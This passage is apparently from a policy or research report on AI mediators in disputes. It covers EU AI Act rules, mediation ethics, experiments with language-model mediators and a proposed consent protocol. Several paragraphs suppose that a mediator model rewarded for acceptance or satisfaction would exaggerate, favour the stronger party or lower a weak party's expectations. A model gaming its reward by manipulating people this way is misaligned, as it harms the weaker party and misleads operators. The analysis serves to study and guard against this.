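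This works for a fixed program, but a language model rewarded for reaching settlements would have the same incentive to exaggerate as Kydd's neutral mediator. The simplest safeguard is to show her the evidence, in this case the client's public court record, so that she can judge it without having to trust the mediator.

### European law in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets extra requirements for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. These include systems that help courts interpret facts and law or apply the law to facts, and systems used in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret this second category narrowly. A dispute-resolution body must be the intended user, and the outcome must have legal effects for the parties. If the process ends in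 a voluntary agreement or a non-binding recommendation, the system falls outside the category.

An AI system that helps an arbitrator decide cases would therefore usually be high-risk, while one that estimates the designer's chances in a voluntary mediation usually would not, even if both do the same legal analysis. This protects the weaker party less than it might seem to, because courts can often enforce a signed settlement as a contract. The draft acknowledges that the line can be unclear. European law lets the parties to a mediation have their agreement made enforceable, with the same effect as a judgment, so the classification depends on national law and the particular case. In a consumer dispute, the outcome needs to bind only the trader for the system to count as high-risk.

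An operator can't avoid the high-risk category just by adding a human reviewer. It also can't split the system into an interviewer, a legal analyst and a solver and classify each separately if together they influence the outcome. Software that only does administrative work, such as transcribing a hearing, normally isn't high-risk.

The European Commission published the draft guidelines for consultation on 19 May 2026. Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, reports in *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. The guidelines are not law, but regulators will probably start from them.

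The duties for these high-risk systems do not apply until 2 December 2027, the date set by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July. A system already on the market by then has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private arbitration service could therefore launch an AI system in November 2027 and avoid the high-risk duties for as long as it did so without significantly changing its design.

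The same amendment helps operators test for bias by extending a legal basis for processing sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to systems that aren't high-risk. The processing must be strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

Other duties already apply to mediators that aren't high-risk. The AI Act's transparency rules, which are meant to help people recognise when they are dealing with AI, took effect on 2 August 2026 (Piñeiro, 2026, *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*). An operator in the European Union could no longer safely tell an AI interviewer not to mention that it is an AI, as Bergen and Kraus did in their experiment.

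A 2025 amendment to the directive on consumer disputes is due to give consumers further protection. Under the Commission's draft, a dispute-resolution body must tell the parties if it uses automated means to decide whether to take a case or what the outcome should be, and they can ask for a human to review the outcome. This applies to simple formulas as well as AI. But a directive works through national laws, so operators have to check when their own country's version takes effect. The amendment wouldn't help the designer, because she isn't a consumer in her dispute with a business customer.

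### Professional standards

Mediators' professional rules cover some of what the AI Act leaves out. The American *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators*, which three professional bodies adopted in 2005, require mediators to withdraw if they can't remain impartial. The standards allow the parties to pay unequal shares of the fee, but say that a mediator should not accept a fee that depends on the result. An AI service that charges for each agreement reached would conflict with that principle. However, the standards address human mediators, and a software company that employs none may not consider itself bound by them.

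Rules written for AI are less developed. Garcia Ayala and colleagues note that mediation institutions have given little guidance on technology, and that draft guidelines on generative AI exist but nobody enforces them yet. Dispute-resolution bodies can set stricter conditions for their own services. The AAA-ICDR, for example, has a human authorise its AI arbitrator's awards.

A mediation service could put similar conditions in its contract with both parties. The designer would benefit most from a right to have a person review the proposal before she signs, a fee that doesn't depend on whether she settles, and a copy of her own record. The contract should also say who will compensate her if the service breaks one of these promises, since she can't afford to sue the mediator either.

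## What people's acceptance of machine-brokered settlements shows

Suppose 90% of the people who use an AI mediator accept its proposals, and most say they are satisfied. These figures suggest that people find the mediator useful. They don't establish that it is fair, although the operator could present them as evidence of that. The designer, for example, would accept $1,200 and might be relieved to get it, because she expects only $1,000 without a deal.

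Two experiments from 2026 offer the most direct evidence of how people respond when a language model mediates. The AI seems to have helped in both, but neither tested whether it protects the party with less bargaining power.

### New terms at the old price

In the experiment by Yang and Nyarko, the seller was a geography teacher who had bought a web domain by mistake, and the buyer owned a small business. Each pair negotiated by text chat. Participants earned $3, plus a bonus of up to $3 that depended on how good the deal was for them. Anyone who failed to reach a deal got no bonus.

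Pairs in the control group kept whatever deal they reached. In the other group, an AI interviewed each person privately for three minutes, having seen the deal and the chat but not that person's confidential instructions. The AI's proposal then appeared on screen beside the old deal and replaced it only if both people accepted.

Both people accepted the settlement in 65 of 75 pairs. In nine pairs only one person did, and in one pair neither did. People in the AI group also rated their final deals more highly.

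| Statement, rated from 1 to 7 | Control group | AI group |
|---|---|---|
| I am satisfied with the final agreement | 4.90 | 5.64 |
| The agreement feels fair to both sides | 4.84 | 5.55 |
| I am satisfied with the process | 5.20 | 5.84 |
| I think the other side is satisfied | 5.64 | 5.99 |
| The agreement is clear and easy to implement | 6.17 | 6.21 |

All these differences except the last are statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the gain in satisfaction is 0.38 to 1.11 points.

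The price stayed the same in 73 of the 75 pairs and fell in the other two. Only 12 of these pairs had included terms other than price in their first deal, while every AI proposal included some. Most proposals set a closing date and a payment method, or specified who would handle the transfer and pay its fees.

People therefore saw their deals as fairer even though the division of money had hardly changed. That is reasonable, since a clear payment date can make a deal better for both sides. But a seller who had agreed to too low a price still received that price. If the designer had agreed to $1,200, the same procedure would probably have added a payment date and a public credit without raising the price.

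Yang and Nyarko treat the high adoption rate as evidence that the AI routinely found Pareto improvements. Because either person could keep the old deal without penalty, acceptance suggests that both expected to be no worse off. Acceptance is weaker evidence that they were better off, since the scenario was fictional and nobody carried out the new terms. Participants also knew that the bonus depended on the whole agreement, so some may have guessed that a more detailed deal would earn them a larger one.

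The researchers acknowledge that they tested one invented scenario with small stakes and collected ratings immediately. The control group had no comparable conversation after its deal, so some of the extra satisfaction may have come from the attention of an interviewer, or from hearing in advance that the AI would look for "win-win improvements". A stronger test would give the control group a three-minute chat that left its deals unchanged. The two groups also filled at different speeds, and the analysis of satisfaction covers only people who reached a deal.

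The interviews show that people could turn down ideas when doing so was easy. Public recognition or promotion came up in 109 of 152 interviews, but only 29 of the 105 people who expressed a view clearly wanted it. The final proposals were accepted by 93% of men and 92% of women, but Yang and Nyarko did not compare people in stronger and weaker bargaining positions.

### Calmer sellers, but no clear gain in settlements

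Refusing a deal cost more in Hale and Gratch's experiment, where participants lost a bonus of up to $3 if they didn't reach one. Even so, about half of the disputes over the basketball jersey ended without a deal. The impasse rate was 47.3% with the AI, 54.2% with no mediator and 58.0% with a novice human, but each group had fewer than 60 disputes, so the AI's lower rate could easily be due to chance (p = 0.53). Compared with having no mediator, the AI could plausibly reduce the impasse rate by as much as 25 percentage points or increase it by as much as 11.

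The evidence on emotion is stronger. A language model scored the emotions in each message from 0 to 1. After the AI mediator spoke, the sellers' average score for anger, fear and sadness combined fell from 0.24 to 0.18, and their score for joy and compassion rose from 0.09 to 0.14. Neither score changed significantly after a human mediator spoke. The scoring was rough, though. The model's anger ratings had a correlation of 0.58 with human ratings, but the correlations for sadness and fear were only 0.10 and 0.03. A seller might also write more calmly because she has given up on getting her money.

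Hale and Gratch also measured joint gains. Each seller divided 100 points among the refund, the two reviews and the apologies, while the AI buyer's points were fixed. A party scored higher when the deal delivered the items worth the most points to it. When the two sides valued different things, which left more room for trades, pairs with the AI mediator tended to score higher in total than pairs with a human one. This difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). The difference in the sellers' own scores was significant (p = 0.04), but the difference in the buyers' was not (p = 0.16).

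Walking away scored zero for both sides, so the results can't show how the AI would treat someone with a worse fallback than their opponent. Sellers also learned only in a debriefing at the end which of the other participants had been AI, so people's responses to the mediator's messages may differ from how they would respond to a mediator they knew was a machine.

### What earlier studies found about trust

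Researchers compared software with human neutrals well before language models could mediate. *Can computers be fair?* (Sela, 2018) compared people's experiences of software-run and human-run online mediation and arbitration. The study focused on procedural justice, or whether people feel that a process treats them fairly. A later review, *The Roles AI Is (and Should Be) Playing in Dispute Resolution* (Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy, 2026), cites Sela's study among the evidence that attitudes to AI depend on who controls the outcome.

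An older experiment is more directly relevant to power. Lee and Baykal (2017), in *Algorithmic Mediation in Group Decisions*, studied Spliddit, a free website that uses mathematically fair rules to divide things like rent and chores. In their first study, 30% of 55 participants rated the fairness of their own result 4 or lower on a seven-point scale. Many thought everyone should do the same amount of work, whatever their preferences. Others would have given something up for a person who cared more, but the site could not take this into account.

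In the second study, 103 people divided real kitchen chores, either with Spliddit's algorithm or by talking. They rated the fairness of their own share at 4.76 on average with the algorithm and 6 after a discussion. People who said they tended to lead groups thought discussion was much fairer to the group than the algorithm, while people with little influence rated the two about the same. One participant who took the lead recalled, "I was able to get my pick of tasks," and a quieter one let the others choose and ended up washing dishes.

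The effect of influence was only borderline significant and didn't appear in people's ratings of their own shares, but it suggests that powerful users may prefer a process they can lead. About a quarter of the people in the discussion groups also assumed that because others had agreed to do their chores, they thought the chores were fair, which is the same assumption an operator makes when it treats acceptance as proof of fairness.

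People can also trust one mediator less than another without seeing it as less fair. In *Evaluating an Automated Mediator for Joint Narratives in a Conflict Situation* (2019), Zancanaro, Stock and colleagues had 48 pairs of Hebrew- and Arabic-speaking students create illustrated stories about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Either a trained human or a simple program prompted them to express their differences and then look for common ground. Students rated their trust in the human at 5.15 out of 6 and in the program at 4.44, but they thought the two were equally unlikely to favour the other side.

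The researchers didn't tell the students which kind of mediator they had, and 36 of the 48 whose mediator was a program thought it was a person. So most of them couldn't have trusted it less because it was a machine. Anger towards the other group fell with both mediators, but willingness to compromise did not change significantly. This is another reason not to treat a calmer conversation as progress towards a settlement.

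People do seem to care whether a machine is in charge when it has the power to decide. *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, reports two experiments in which people saw proceedings before an AI judge as less fair than those before a human judge. The gap narrowed when the AI judge held a hearing and gave decisions that people could interpret. According to Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy, doubts about accuracy explained 29% of the gap, while the loss of a chance to be heard explained only 2%.

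A mediator should give people a hearing and clear explanations. But an operator could add both to a system that always proposed $1,200, and the designer might then trust it more without being any better off.

Language models changed some of these comparisons. Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy found that earlier studies mostly credited AI with consistency and accuracy, and humans with empathy. They then describe the Habermas Machine, which reads the opinions of people divided over an issue and writes a statement they might all support. In a 2024 study, participants consistently preferred its statements to those of trained human mediators, and their views moved closer together. Outside experts also rated its statements clearer and fairer. But nobody loses money by supporting a statement, whereas the client pays for every extra dollar the designer gets.

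Other studies asked observers to judge a mediator's messages. Tan, Westermann and colleagues (2024), in *Robots in the Middle*, had people and a language model respond to 50 written disputes. Evaluators who didn't know who had written each message rated the model's messages as equal to or better than the human ones in 84% of cases, and its choice of how to intervene as equal or better in 62%. The evaluators had legal backgrounds but were not experts in mediation.

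One of their examples shows what such ratings can miss. A person asked someone to delete a photo of them from social media, and the other person refused and mocked them. The human-written message said that keeping the photo up without consent was illegal and that it had to come down. The model suggested posting a different picture that both found funny. The evaluator preferred the model's message, which is friendlier and may be more likely to work. But if the legal claim was correct, the model left out the weaker party's best argument.

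Hale, Kim and colleagues similarly found in *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?* that 71 of 106 observers preferred a model's intervention to a novice's. In their second study, which covered 98 live disputes, novices who mediated more like a model got better results. This doesn't prove that copying the model would help, because more skilled novices might both resemble it and do better for other reasons.

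### Four measures that can disagree

These studies measured different things, each of which can be misleading. Acceptance is whether the parties agree to a settlement, and satisfaction is whether they are pleased with it. Perceived fairness is whether they think the settlement or the process was fair. Measured fairness is whether the settlement meets a stated standard, such as the legal merits.

| Measure | How it can look good after a poor settlement |
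|---|---|
| Acceptance | The party has no better option |
| Satisfaction | The party expected even less |
| Perceived fairness | The mediator was polite, and the party doesn't know what similar people received |
| Measured fairness | The operator chose a weak standard or recorded a fallback incorrectly |

In Lee and Baykal's first study, a division met a mathematical standard but seemed unfair to some of the people involved. Conversely, people with the weaker agent in Anthropic's Project Deal got worse prices but rated their deals as about equally fair.

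Acceptance and satisfaction can also move in different directions. In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) simulated mediations based on 330 real Chinese disputes. When they told every simulated party to put the others' interests first, the share of cases in which everyone accepted rose from 82% to 97%, but average satisfaction fell from 54.8 to 53.4 out of 100. The researchers call this surface-level consensus.

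The parties in that simulation were language models instructed to be accommodating, so their higher acceptance is unsurprising. Real people may behave differently. But the result shows how an operator that reported only acceptance could mistake a party's giving in for successful mediation.

### Why a poor fallback produces more acceptance

Suppose a mediator's proposals in disputes like the designer's are spread evenly between $1,000 and $6,000. The client would accept any of them, and the designer would accept any that at least matched her fallback. The table shows what happens as her fallback improves, counting a settlement as fair if it meets the $4,000 floor based on her hours of work.

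| Her situation | Fallback | Proposals she accepts | Average accepted payment | Accepted payments that meet the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | $1,000 | 100% | $3,500 | 40% |
| A free clinic takes her case | $3,000 | 60% | $4,500 | 67% |
| A cheap small claims court is available | $4,500 | 30% | $5,250 | 100% |

A party accepts most often when her position is worst. With a $1,000 fallback, she would accept every proposal, so her acceptance doesn't show whether a proposal is fair. With a $4,500 fallback, she can refuse anything below the floor.

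People don't follow this rule exactly. Anger leads some to refuse offers that would leave them better off, as may have happened in many of Hale and Gratch's disputes. Urgency leads others to accept less than they expect to get by waiting. The designer might take $900 on Friday rather than an expected $1,000 after a year-long lawsuit.

An operator that trains its mediator to maximise acceptance could make this worse. Suppose the mediator has information that the designer would take anything above $1,000, while the client's limit is equally likely to be any amount from $2,000 to $6,000. A proposal of $4,000 would succeed half the time, and one of $2,000 would always succeed. A mediator rewarded only for acceptance would never propose more than $2,000. It would favour the client without being instructed to, because the client is more likely to reject a proposal.

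Rewarding satisfaction instead would not solve the problem. The mediator could learn to lower the designer's expectations before making its proposal, so that the designer would be pleasantly surprised by $2,000.

### A protocol for real consent

The designer's consent is meaningful only if she understands the settlement, knows what she is giving up and can refuse. The following protocol is a starting point for operators, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

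The mediator should first tell her plainly that it is an AI, which standard of fairness it uses, who pays for it, and that it cannot make her accept anything. This may lower her trust, but trust is a poor basis for consent if it depends on her mistaking a program for a person.

Before she answers a proposal, she should see it beside a reference outcome and the consequences of refusing. Yang and Nyarko's review screen compared two deals, which made sense because their participants had already reached one. The designer has no deal yet, so her screen might look like this:

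| Question | What the designer sees |
|---|---|
| What is the proposal? | $3,500, paid from escrow on Friday |
| How did the mediator calculate it? | It splits what both sides would save by avoiding court |
| What is the reference outcome? | $5,000, the estimated value of your claim before legal costs |
| What would you give up? | The right to claim the rest of the $10,000 |
| What happens if you refuse? | You can ask for another proposal or go to court. You expect about $1,000 from court after costs. |
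| Who can help you decide? | A free legal clinic, with its telephone number and opening hours |

The mediator should then ask her to explain, in her own words, how much she will receive, what she can no longer claim and what happens if she says no. A ticked box marked "I understand" would not reveal confusion about these points. If she gets something wrong, the mediator should explain it again. If she is still confused, a person should take over.

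She also needs time, so the proposal could stay open for seven days unless she answers those questions and accepts sooner. The screen should have no countdown clock, and silence should count as a refusal.

Refusing a settlement should take no more steps than accepting it, and a party shouldn't have to give a reason for refusing. The mediator may ask once whether a different term would help, but it shouldn't keep trying to persuade them.

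Each side should answer privately, and the mediator should announce only whether both accepted. Suppose the designer accepts $3,500 and the client refuses. If the client learned her answer, it would know she would take $3,500 and could offer less in the next round. Under this rule, a party that refuses never learns whether the other accepted. The designer can still work out that the client refused, because she accepted and the mediator announced that they had not both done so.

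A follow-up survey can reveal problems that a survey on the day of the settlement would miss. A month later, someone independent of the mediator should ask both parties whether the client paid in full and on time, whether each side carried out the other terms, and whether they would accept the same deal again. The survey should include people who refused or dropped out, since leaving them out would make the service look better than it is. If the designer lost money because the mediator recorded a fact incorrectly, she should be able to reopen the settlement.

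The operator should publish results broken down by the parties' power. Useful groupings include parties with good and poor alternatives to settling, those with and without lawyers, and first-time and repeat users. In Albuquerque, the overall average for mediation hid a large gap between Anglo men and minority men.

The operator should report all four measures for each group. Suppose freelancers without lawyers receive 64% of the reference outcome on average, while those with lawyers receive 92%. Those without lawyers might still accept more proposals (95% versus 80%) and rate their satisfaction slightly higher (5.6 out of 7 versus 5.5). Acceptance and satisfaction alone would suggest that the service works slightly better for people without lawyers, and would not reveal the gap in what they receive.

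Small services may struggle to detect such a gap. If payments within each group have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points of the reference outcome, an 80% chance of detecting a five-point gap requires about 250 cases per group:

n = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × 20 / 5)² ≈ 251

This test compares two separate groups, so it needs more cases than the paired tests for bias, in which each dispute serves as its own control.

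The operator should also find out what happened to people who refused a proposal, because comparing only settled cases can exaggerate the effect of power. In the example with evenly spread proposals, the designer's average accepted payment rises by $1,000, from $3,500 to $4,500, when the clinic takes her case. But she then refuses 40% of proposals and falls back on a claim worth $3,000. Her average across all cases is therefore $3,900, so the clinic's help is worth $400 to her.
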